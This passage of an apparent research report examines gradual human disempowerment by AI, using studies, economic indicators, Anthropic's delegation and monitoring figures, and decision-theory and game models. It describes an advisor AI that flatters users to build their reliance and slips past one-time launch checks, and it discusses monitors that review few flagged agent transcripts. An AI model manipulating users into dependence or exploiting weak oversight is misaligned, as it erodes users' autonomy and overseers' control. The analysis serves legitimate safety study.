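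The attackers could have called off the attack that triggers the collapse. But they need not have seen this as a choice between civilisation and collapse, and calling it off would have left the same fragile society exposed to the next shock. For everyone else, the attack is an outside event, like the war or natural disaster that sets off Christiano's correlated failure. Their choices came earlier, when manufacturers could have secured their devices and legislatures could have passed the taxes. After the blackout, governments can still choose to cooperate, but years of mistrust have made that much harder.

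The example doesn't show how much of the harm comes from the trigger and how much from the accumulated damage. Kasirzadeh writes that a "modest perturbation" could be enough once society is sufficiently fragile, but the trigger in the example, a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids, would badly hurt a healthy society too. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed. That connection explains why a crisis would spread but not why people could never recover, and the world did recover from the worst of the pandemic.

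Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies that would track how damage builds up across sectors, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Such a network could create a decision point during a slow accumulation, because somebody would have the job of warning people before the trigger came. Researchers would first have to work out how much accumulated damage is dangerous, a question Kasirzadeh leaves open.

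### Short-sighted budgets

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, attributes the same loss of influence to governments' familiar habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting slow dangers. Sahoo argues that AI systems competing for attention make short, emotional crises look more urgent than larger structural problems. Governments then move money and experts from prevention to emergencies, until they can no longer plan ahead or challenge AI systems' recommendations. Meanwhile, the values that people wrote into those systems stay fixed, and nobody has the expertise to revise them. In this scenario, elections continue and parliaments still pass budgets, but AI systems make the decisions that matter.

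Sahoo puts this into a simple equation. Each year, people's capacity to contest AI decisions shrinks by up to 8%, depending on how much they delegate, and by another 9% if they leave the capacity unused:

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09)

C is the capacity, and D is the share of decisions that people have delegated. If they delegate everything, D is 1 and they lose 17% of their remaining capacity each year. Half is gone in under four years, and about 6% is left after 15. Sahoo places the point of no return at 15 to 20 years under these settings, and at 8 to 50 years under others.

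Sahoo treats it as a robust finding that every setting has a point of no return, but this follows from the form of the equation. Nothing in it can raise capacity, such as training new experts or taking back a task, so capacity can only fall or stay level. Sahoo also reports that a full set of reforms would let capacity recover, which this equation can't produce. The historical evidence has problems too. According to Sahoo, US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 (about 86% of all federal spending) to $92 billion in 2024 (about 52%), but the percentages can't be right because the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. The model therefore gives no usable date, though the mechanism remains plausible.

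The recurring choice in this mechanism is how much a government spends on prevention each year. It can always find a more urgent use for the money, and no single budget does much harm. Sahoo also warns that formal channels for objecting to AI decisions could make matters worse, because people may accept more delegation to AI when they see a complaints procedure, even if complaints almost never succeed.

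Sahoo's main remedy is to write a budget for prevention into the constitution, where only a supermajority can change it, and to require human deliberation for some important decisions. Legislators would then set prevention funding once, in calm conditions, instead of every year in the middle of a crisis. They would have to accept some waste, because the protected offices would keep their money even when an emergency elsewhere needed it more.

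## Whether people would notice in time

A legislature can protect its prevention budget, or tax AI before it comes to depend on the revenue, only if enough of its members see that people are losing influence. They may miss it if the economy is growing and public services are improving. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose indicators that would track human influence directly.

### What can be measured now

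Statisticians already track two useful measures, the shares of US GDP that go to labour and to consumer spending. Both have been fairly stable, so a lasting fall in either would stand out. Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to report AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital. National accounts normally divide income between those two, so if a firm replaces a clerk with an AI system, the money it saves is counted as profit, along with the earnings from its buildings and lorries. A fall in labour's share would therefore not show whether AI was the cause.

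Another proposed indicator is the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. This is harder to count, because if a board spends two minutes approving a plan written by AI, its records will still show a human decision. Anthropic has some partial measurements. Its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its model Claude, includes AI autonomy as one of five measures. In a study of about 400,000 coding sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic also found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. Both measurements cover only Anthropic's customers, and neither can show how people divided such decisions before they had AI to delegate to.

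Kulveit and colleagues' proposed measures for politics include the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it. A parliamentary clerk could count pages and cross-references today. But most citizens could not understand tax law long before AI, so a high count would not show that anything had changed. A government could also lower the count by shortening its statutes and moving the detail into guidance that only machines read. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of the systems they want to measure lack an external reference point. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces human influence.

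### Signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Their cultural indicators include how many people form relationships with AI and how deep those relationships are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied something close to this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

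They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when that isn't her own view, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

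A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the study mainly measures the potential for each kind of distortion. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, a user who occasionally asks for the AI's opinion counts as mild, and one who trusts only the AI's ethical guidance counts as severe. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every severe case as moderate would pass.

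| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or actions | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe vulnerability of the user, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had actually acted against their values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

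These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

The trend analysis used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talk about can't fully explain the increase, but a change in who gives ratings might. For example, if 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying, and the model improves so that 300 complaints about simple mistakes disappear, the worrying share rises from 5% to about 7% without any new worrying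 conversations.

A company that watched only customer satisfaction could mistake a growing problem for an improvement. Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. Ratings fell well below average where users had acted on the AI's words and showed signs of regret, for example after sending a message it had written, but stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs. People apparently noticed a message that didn't sound like them more readily than a belief that was wrong. Training on human preferences need not make the problem worse, however. When Sharma and colleagues tested a standard model of those preferences on 360 prompts designed to elicit distorting behaviour from an AI, selecting the answers it scored highest did not change the rate much.

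None of this measures collective control. A man who asks Claude to write every message to his girlfriend can still vote, strike and earn a wage, while people in a country where nobody had an unhealthy conversation with a chatbot could still lose their wages to machines. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. Their data cannot show whether this is happening, because they examined single conversations and did not follow users over time or into their jobs.

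### Why a check at launch can miss growing reliance

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) examines how reliance on an AI could grow over a long relationship. Oberman starts from an old idea in AI safety, that a system which can only give advice is safe because people can ignore it. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. It is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she can't reconstruct the route alone. Her goals haven't changed, and she never felt that she was losing anything.

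The model works in rounds, and each round has the following parts:

1. The user follows the advice with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. ε is therefore the user's current reliance.
2. The advisor either gives the most helpful answer or sends a message that builds reliance, for example by flattering the user. The second kind is slightly less useful, so it earns less approval now.
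3. The user's approval is the advisor's reward. It rises with ε, because someone who already defers to the advisor questions its answers less.
4. Reliance then changes according to this equation:

ε(next round) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades without such messages. The factor (1 − ε) means there is less left to gain as reliance grows.

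In Oberman's numerical example, a reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 units and closes 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance. Reliance doesn't fade, and approval counts for 5% less with each round of delay. If reliance starts at zero, one such message adds 0.01 units of approval to every later round. In a 15-round session, those gains are worth about 0.097 in total, less than the 0.1 lost, so the best strategy is just to answer. In a 16-round session, they are worth about 0.102, so building reliance yields a net gain.

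If the relationship has no end, the advisor's best strategy with these figures is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until ε reaches about 47%, and then only answer. The user in the example values a hard task and would always choose it without advice, but the advisor keeps recommending an easier one. By round 64, the user gives up the hard task nearly half the time. A reward for approval and sufficient time are enough to cause this, even if the advisor has no hidden plan to take power.

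Suppose a safety inspector tests the advisor at launch, when the user's reliance on it (ε) is zero, and correctly finds that no single answer can change what the user does. That finding depends on ε, which later conversations raise. After 64 rounds, the same answer changes the user's behaviour nearly half the time. Even if the inspector repeats the check on each message, every message will pass if the check asks only whether its effect exceeds the user's current reliance, because one message can never shift behaviour by more than ε.

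Oberman finds that two safeguards do better because the conversation can't change them. An outside cap on reliance limits how much more control the user can lose, and wiping the advisor's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Both give up some useful help, and neither reverses what the advice has already led people to do. It is also unclear who would enforce a cap for a whole society, since regulators use AI too, so Oberman claims a guarantee only for a single relationship.

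This is a mathematical argument without data on real users. It assumes that approval rises with reliance. The ratings in *Who's in Charge?* are consistent with this but don't prove it. The argument also leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, such as a driver who guesses from the suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks another road. Still, the objection to the launch check applies to any quantity that use can change, so inspectors would have to measure reliance repeatedly after release. For example, a company could occasionally withhold advice from some consenting users and see what they choose.

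### Work delegated to Claude inside Anthropic

Some of the most detailed figures on delegation come from Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. The Decoder gives the same figure for production code, but over 90% when scripts and experiments are included. By October, the company's securities filing put Claude's share at 90%, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The rise from 80% to 90% shows an increase in delegation only if both figures count the same code.

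The share of code written by AI is weak evidence of who decided what to build. Human review of the code had become the bottleneck by the summer, so people were still checking it, but the company had a reason to check less.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, comes closer to measuring who directs the work. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI does most of the work from high-level instructions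 and people only supervise.

By this method, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. The rise is striking even if the exact figure is wrong. But the raters were copies of the model they were rating, so they may share its blind spots. Outsiders also can't repeat the rating without the company's records.

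People can delegate on this scale and keep full control if the supervision works. IT之家 also reports Anthropic's figures on supervision. In August, an automated monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors examine finished work and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 reach a human reviewer. Fifty could be enough if the monitors reliably rank the worst cases first, but is far too few otherwise, and the number doesn't show how well they rank them. Human reviewers at the company had also dismissed some correct alarms as false that spring.

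Outside evaluators could check, and Anthropic plans to give several organisations the kind of access its own risk teams have. In the first results, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Full access would not have settled the question, because much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. Other companies may publish less, since public information on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

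### What would count as an alarm

A high level of delegation is a poor warning sign, because people who delegate a task may still be able to take it back. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that a widening gap between what AI can do and what institutions can control doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because the existing safeguards may have been stronger than necessary. A better warning sign would combine how much people have delegated with whether they can still correct or reverse it. Nobody knows exactly where the thresholds lie, but the trend in both measures would be informative.

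One warning sign inside an AI company would be AI leading a growing share of the work while supervisors miss more and more of the errors that evaluators have planted in it. Another would be staff no longer being able to complete a sample of the work without the AI. Anthropic's three published measurements cover the work that AI does, the oversight of its agents and the use of computing power. Tests for these signs would be a useful addition.

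The company's leaders would have to respond first, by restoring human review or slowing the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and expects to lose to rivals unless AI takes over improving AI. On that reading, governments or the whole industry would have to respond to an alarm inside one company. Evaluators such as METR can report a problem but can't order anyone to fix it.

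Among consumers, the warning sign would be that the same users rely on the AI more over time and less often disagree with it or choose differently without it. Developers could respond by shortening the system's memory or changing its training, though their approval ratings might fall. Users who like the conversations that put them at risk are unlikely to demand these changes, so a consumer regulator might have to.

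In the economy, the warning sign would be several years in which labour's share of GDP and consumer spending's share both fell while GDP grew. If only labour's share fell, people might be living on dividends or state payments, and companies would still need them as customers. If both fell, people would be losing influence as workers and as buyers. Legislatures and finance ministries would have to respond with taxes, ownership rules or requirements for human oversight, and they would have to do so during a boom, using figures that take years to form a clear trend. By contrast, Claude's share of research at Anthropic went from under 1% to 26% in six months.

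## Series of small steps with no obvious place to stop

A government with good figures on delegation to AI may still not know when to act on them, because each further step of delegation can look worth taking. Economists and philosophers studied this problem long before anyone raised it about AI.

The economist Alfred Kahn described how small choices add up in markets in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). If a hundred consumers each choose option x, their choices add up to a large result, X = 100x. Kahn points out, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), that the same people might have voted against X if anyone had asked them. Consumers can lose out because they make only the narrow choices and are never asked about X.

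Suppose a town's railway loses $60,000 a year. Each of the 1,000 residents would pay $100 a year to have a train available when snow closes the roads, so the line is worth $100,000 a year to them. But each day they decide only whether to take the train or drive, and on most days driving is easier. The line closes, although $60 a year from each resident would have saved it. The manager who closes it makes a large decision, but bases it on ticket sales, which don't measure what people would have paid to keep the line.

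According to Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, only a government can put the large decision to voters, and it often fails to because of special interests or a lack of foresight. With AI, customers might likewise each choose the cheaper automated bank until no bank employs people, without ever voting on whether they wanted that.

### The self-torturer

Kahn's problem involves many people, but the philosopher Warren Quinn showed in 1990 that one person with full control over every decision can get into similar trouble. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) quotes his set-up. A man wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body, with a dial that runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may try out different settings and compare them. He then returns the dial to where it was, and either leaves it there or is paid $10,000 to move it up one setting.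 He can never move it down.

He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, but he can between settings that are far apart. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give all of it back to turn the device off. (White notes that the pain need not be extreme at any one moment, since it will last for the rest of his life.)

The man prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Philosophers call such preferences intransitive because they form a circle instead of a ranking. He has no competitors and knows from his trials what the high settings feel like, but he can still end up in agony by choosing the option he prefers each week.

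One reply is that some of the steps must have been bad bargains. If avoiding the pain at 1,000 is worth more than $10 million to the self-torturer, the thousand steps each did him, on average, more than $10,000 worth of harm. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy defend a similar view, discussed in Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012). If the self-torturer described the pain at each setting many times, he might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4%. That would be evidence of a small increase in pain, which he should take into account.

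Tenenbaum and Raffman answer with the case of Barry, who has chronic back pain. Researchers offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. It seems reasonable for him to accept, however much pain he is already in. But if one particular step on the dial were a bad bargain, Barry should refuse this one-off offer if his pain were already at that level. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a step can be reasonable on its own even when it belongs to a series that nobody should complete.

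White thinks the self-torturer goes wrong by only comparing each week's next setting with his current one, so his baseline rises with every step. He should also compare settings that are far apart and ask whether the money he would earn by going from one to the other is worth the extra pain. At $10,000 a step, going from 100 to 600 would earn him $5 million, and he may well decide that this is too little for the added pain, even though each of the 500 steps seemed worth taking.

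### Choosing where to stop

Quinn's own answer is that the self-torturer should choose a stopping point at the start and keep to it unless he learns something new. White adopts Erik Carlson's method for finding that point. The self-torturer considers only settings that are far enough apart to feel different, such as 0, 50, 100, 150 and so on. If he prefers 300 to every lower setting on this list, but finds 350 worse than one of them, he should plan to stop at 300.

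The plan is hard to keep when he reaches 300, because 301 will feel the same and pay another $10,000. Michael Bratman, who also favours planning, argues that if he breaks his plan he can expect to slide to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt this, because a person who planned to stop at 25 might stop at 26 instead, with more money and no noticeable extra pain, and it is hard to say what she did wrong. White objects that a man who never makes a plan and ends up in agony has clearly made a mistake, even though he has not broken a plan.

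Tenenbaum and Raffman propose that several stopping points are acceptable and none is compulsory. They compare a life without serious pain to writing a book. An author has to work on many afternoons, but the book doesn't depend on any particular one. If she always reads one more newspaper article before starting, she will never finish the book, though no single article prevents it. Similarly, the self-torturer must stop before the pain becomes unacceptable, but she may stop at any of several settings, even though she would gain from one more step. If she never stops, her conduct as a whole is irrational but no single step is. They call this "top-down irrationality".

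White finds this incomplete. Suppose a nearby nuclear plant is leaking radiation and you could easily finish your article at home. It would be absurd to stay in the office just because writing the article requires some typing. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that there are limits to when people may put a long-term project first, but White says they don't explain what the limits are. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that their case for revising the theory of rational choice fails if the puzzle is only a version of the old paradox of the heap. (Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet taking every grain does not.)

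White's own solution does not require the self-torturer to have made a plan. He may take the next step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the start. So if he has drifted to setting 700 without a plan, he makes a mistake each week he continues. The rule applies only if he could have foreseen the choices he would face and nothing relevant has changed unexpectedly.

The answers of Quinn and of Tenenbaum and Raffman work well together for someone who has to set a limit. If many stopping points are acceptable, any one will be partly arbitrary, and the person who chooses it doesn't have to prove that the next step would be a disaster. But if nobody chooses one in advance, nobody has a particular reason to stop this week instead of next week.

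### From carbon emissions to delegated work

The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) explains that the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou noticed the same pattern in environmental damage. Taking a gas-guzzling car out for fun gives the driver some pleasure and does no meaningful harm by itself, and the driver has the same reason to go out again the next day.

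Andreou argues that a group could ruin its environment even if its members had no conflicts of interest. People often blame such damage on these conflicts, in which each driver or country leaves the sacrifice to others. But suppose a ruler cares about all her citizens and can order any number of them to cut their emissions. Exempting one more citizen spares that person some trouble and makes no noticeable difference to the climate. If she reasons this way each time, she will exempt everybody.

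Christiano and Critch both look to agreements between rivals as a way to avoid gradual loss of control. An agreement could remove the pressure to compete, but the parties would still have to decide how much delegation to AI is too much, and they could always find a reason to allow a little more.

Some writers on AI describe the same pattern without mentioning Quinn. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that control will erode through "small, apparently sensible decisions" that each save some time or money. Sienicki and Sienicki call one route to disempowerment "accumulated delegation", in which individually reasonable decisions together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and revise objectives. The detailed comparison with the self-torturer below is this report's own.

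Suppose the staff of a public benefits office make 1,000 kinds of decision. Each week the director can hand one kind to an AI system, starting with changes of address, and each transfer saves $10,000 a year. No single transfer noticeably reduces what her staff can do. After 1,000 weeks the office saves $10 million a year, but nobody in the office can run the service without the system or tell whether it is refusing claims lawfully. The director would gladly give up the savings to return to the way the office worked before, but she cannot say in which week she should have stopped.

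Drawing on the proposed solutions, the director could check the office every fifty transfers against how it was at the start, instead of against the week before. She could also decide early on that people will always handle appeals. Unlike the self-torturer, who can try the high settings to learn what they feel like, she can't try complete dependence and then go back. But she could switch the AI off for a week to see what her staff can still do, although claimants would get slower service that week.

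Asking her to approve every transfer would help less than a periodic review. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who receive too many requests may approve them without much thought. A thousand weekly approvals could easily become a formality, while a review every fifty weeks would give her twenty chances to look at the whole change.

Staff turnover makes the problem worse. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine an amnesiac self-torturer, who has forgotten the earlier steps and doesn't expect further ones. He seems reasonable each time he takes the money, even though he ends up in agony. Similarly, in an office that changes its director every two years, each new director may take the arrangement she inherits as normal. Good records of what staff used to be able to do would let her make the comparison that the amnesiac can't.

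The comparison also has weak points. The director can take work back for some time, until dependence makes that impractical, whereas the self-torturer can never turn the dial down. New AI models also keep changing what she has to weigh. Quinn and White hold that an earlier plan binds only while nothing relevant has changed unexpectedly, so a more reliable model may be a good reason to reconsider a limit. It is also a convenient excuse, and AI companies have had similar trouble with commitments they made in advance.

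The steps aren't always small, either. Anthropic's staff almost certainly noticed how quickly Claude came to lead a quarter of the company's AI research, and competition probably explains more of such a rapid change than Quinn's puzzle does.

Quinn stipulates that the last setting is terrible, but people disagree about whether extensive delegation to AI would be. *Gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user* observes that "there is no alarm" when a person stops using their own judgement, because every step was sensible. It states with fair confidence that successful delegation encourages more delegation, but with much less confidence that this leads to lasting disempowerment rather than ordinary, beneficial help.

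### Games with a known or hidden threshold

The self-torturer's difficulty is that his pain has no clear threshold. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studies groups of players facing a danger that does have an exact threshold, which they may or may not know.

Four hundred students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played the game in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. They could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15 in a "catastrophe". The students first proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding. They then bought their chips in a single round.

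For half of the groups the threshold was 150 chips. For the others, a computerised spinning wheel picked a number from 100 to 200, all equally likely, after the students had bought their chips. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the students knew the size of the loss.

| Threshold | Loss per player | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | €15 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 chips | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 |
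| 100 to 200 chips | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 chips | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 |

Groups did no worse when they didn't know how bad the catastrophe would be, but they did much worse when they didn't know the threshold, the number of chips needed to avoid it. Only four of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding the catastrophe, and the best of them had a 20% chance. With a €15 loss, groups that knew the threshold proposed 152 chips on average and bought 151, while groups that didn't know it proposed 166 and bought 77. The two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold did so because one player in each bought far fewer chips than pledged.

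A known threshold makes each player's choice decisive. Suppose nine players buy 15 chips each, for a total of 135. If the tenth also buys 15, she spends €6, the group reaches 150, and she goes home with €32.50. If she buys none, she goes home with €22.75. This is a decision point because she knows what she is deciding, has a real alternative and determines the outcome. Her choice has this effect only if the others buy enough, since she can't reach 150 alone. The proposals and pledges helped players trust that the others would do their part.

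When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05, so a €1 chip returns €0.20 to her and €2 to the ten players combined. Buying it is therefore good for the group but bad for the buyer, which makes the game a prisoners' dilemma. The players no longer have a clear decision point, only many small contributions to a probability, like the fifty decisions to rely on AI that each add one percentage point to the risk.

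Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty makes cooperation fail. They kept the loss at €15 and compared five ranges centred on 150 chips. If everyone else cooperates fully, a player who buys one €1 chip fewer saves €0.95, after subtracting the €0.05 she would have earned from it, but raises her expected loss by €15 divided by the width of the range. The two amounts are equal when the width is about 15.8 chips (15 ÷ 0.95), so cooperation should be stable below that width and fail above it.

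| Possible thresholds | Groups that bought enough to be certain of safety | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 condition still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. In the next condition, the range was only ten chips wider, and groups had no chance of avoiding it. Research may therefore have to narrow the uncertainty a great deal before it changes anything.

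In these games, players had one chance to contribute, and the uncertainty never changed. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested warnings that arrive partway through. They had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds, with each person starting with $40. Some groups knew they needed to contribute $120 in total, while the rest knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the groups that didn't know the exact threshold learned that the range had narrowed. A warning that it was now $108 to $132 increased cooperation and lowered the risk of catastrophe, though not reliably. A vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, did not help.

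However, an uncertain threshold is still better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which people cooperated more when facing an uncertain threshold than when facing no threshold. Telling people that a point of no return exists may therefore help even if nobody can say where it is.

### Limits of the comparison with AI

The students at least knew the odds, but nobody has reliable probabilities for a point of no return with AI. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, uncertainty was especially damaging when players did not know even the probabilities. The students could also count one another's chips afterwards, whereas a company's contribution to keeping people in control is hard to measure. The students all had the same budget and faced the same loss, but AI companies and governments are unequal, and some may expect to benefit from a race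 that harms others.

Nobody knows whether the point of no return resembles the students' threshold or the self-torturer's pain. An exact but hidden threshold is a problem mainly because many people share the decision. One person who controlled all ten accounts would buy all 200 chips, since each €1 chip returns €2. If control fades without an exact threshold, a single world authority could still delegate too much, one step at a time.

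People can also create a reason to stop where none exists naturally. An agreed limit on delegation is not enough alone, because crossing it has no automatic consequence. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest attaching penalties, such as trade restrictions against countries that stay out of a treaty. A large enough penalty makes cooperation worthwhile wherever the real threshold lies.

The biggest difference is in the stakes, and in the model this could favour cooperation. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, with all else equal, the critical width would rise from 15.8 chips to about 158. Full cooperation would then be stable even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. The games therefore don't show that uncertainty must defeat cooperation on AI, where people could lose far more than €15. But decision-makers also have to believe in the danger. A player who saw only a 10% chance that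 the €150 loss was real would expect to lose €15, and so would have no more reason to cooperate than the students had.

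## Whether one company or country could have refused

A company director may believe in the danger, know roughly where she ought to stop, and still say afterwards that she couldn't have refused. She could mean that refusing was impossible, perhaps because the law required her to go ahead. She could also mean that refusing would have ruined her company, or that it would have changed nothing because a rival would have done the same work. The executive in Karnofsky's story, called A, combines the last two claims, arguing that the company has to stay ahead and that a less cautious one would go ahead anyway.

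These claims differ on who, if anyone, had a choice that mattered, which is a separate question from how much blame the director deserves. If refusing was impossible, she had no decision to make. If refusing would have meant too great a loss, she did have one, and somebody who could reduce that loss might have changed her answer. If one refusal would have changed nothing, the choice that mattered belonged to whoever could get several companies to refuse together.

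### Ten firms that all lose by automating

In an invented game, ten firms each decide whether to automate. Each firm that automates earns 5 but costs all ten firms, including itself, 1 each. If nobody automates, every firm ends at 0.

Whatever the others do, a firm gains 4 by automating, because it earns 5 and bears only 1 of the cost it creates. So all ten automate. Each earns 5 but loses 1 for every firm that automates, including itself, and ends at −5. This is a prisoners' dilemma, like the decision to buy a €1 chip in the climate games with an uncertain threshold.

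If one firm refuses while the other nine automate, it ends at −9 instead of −5, and each of the others rises from −5 to −4. Refusing is therefore possible. It leaves the firm 4 worse off and the ten firms together 5 better off. The claim that refusing changes nothing holds only if a rival takes over the refuser's work, as Critch assumes in the production web. The total harm to each firm then stays at 10, and the refuser ends at −10 without having reduced it.

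Several firms can do better by refusing together. Each member of the group gives up 5 but avoids a loss of 1 for every member that refuses, so in a group of six each member is better off by 1. The members end at −4, while the four firms outside the group end at 1. But each member could gain 4 by leaving, so the group needs a way to enforce the agreement.

A government could get every firm to refuse by charging firms for automating. With a charge of 4.5, automating leaves a firm 0.5 worse off than refusing, so all ten refuse and end at 0, and nobody pays. Any charge above 4 works, provided the government enforces it on everyone. If it applied to only one firm, that firm would refuse and end at −9 while its rivals kept automating. If it applied to nine, they would end at −1 and the exempt firm at 4. The nine would still be much better off than at −5, where they end if all ten automate, unless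 the exempt firm grew until it did everybody else's automating as well.

### Firms that would refuse if they trusted the others

Some situations look like this game but need a different remedy. In what game theorists call a stag hunt, hunters catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

Suppose each of ten firms gets 2 if it automates, whatever the others do. A firm that refuses gets 5 if all ten refuse, and 0 if any firm automates. Refusing can be attractive here without a charge, because a firm that is sure the others will refuse does better by refusing too. It should refuse whenever it sees more than a 40% chance that all nine others will, since 40% of 5 is 2. If the nine decide independently and are equally likely to refuse, each must be more than 90% likely to do so for the chance to be that high.

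To tell the two games apart, we would have to know whether a company would still automate if it were certain that its rivals were holding back. It would in the prisoners' dilemma, but not in the stag hunt.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the AI industry as a prisoners' dilemma because everyone may be safer if all companies slow down, but any company that slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits a stag hunt just as well. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. The petition is weak evidence of a stag hunt, because a company in a prisoners' dilemma would also want its rivals to slow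 down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they didn't want a pause yet, but wanted the option of one later, with support from a third party.

A policy with both inspection and penalties would work in either game. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes roughly this, with companies acting collectively and governments taking measures that "shift incentives" and make monitoring easier.

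### How careful a racing team can afford to be

In both games a firm either refuses or doesn't. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which everyone takes part and chooses how careful to be. (Shulman is the same researcher who later criticised Christiano's and Critch's stories.)

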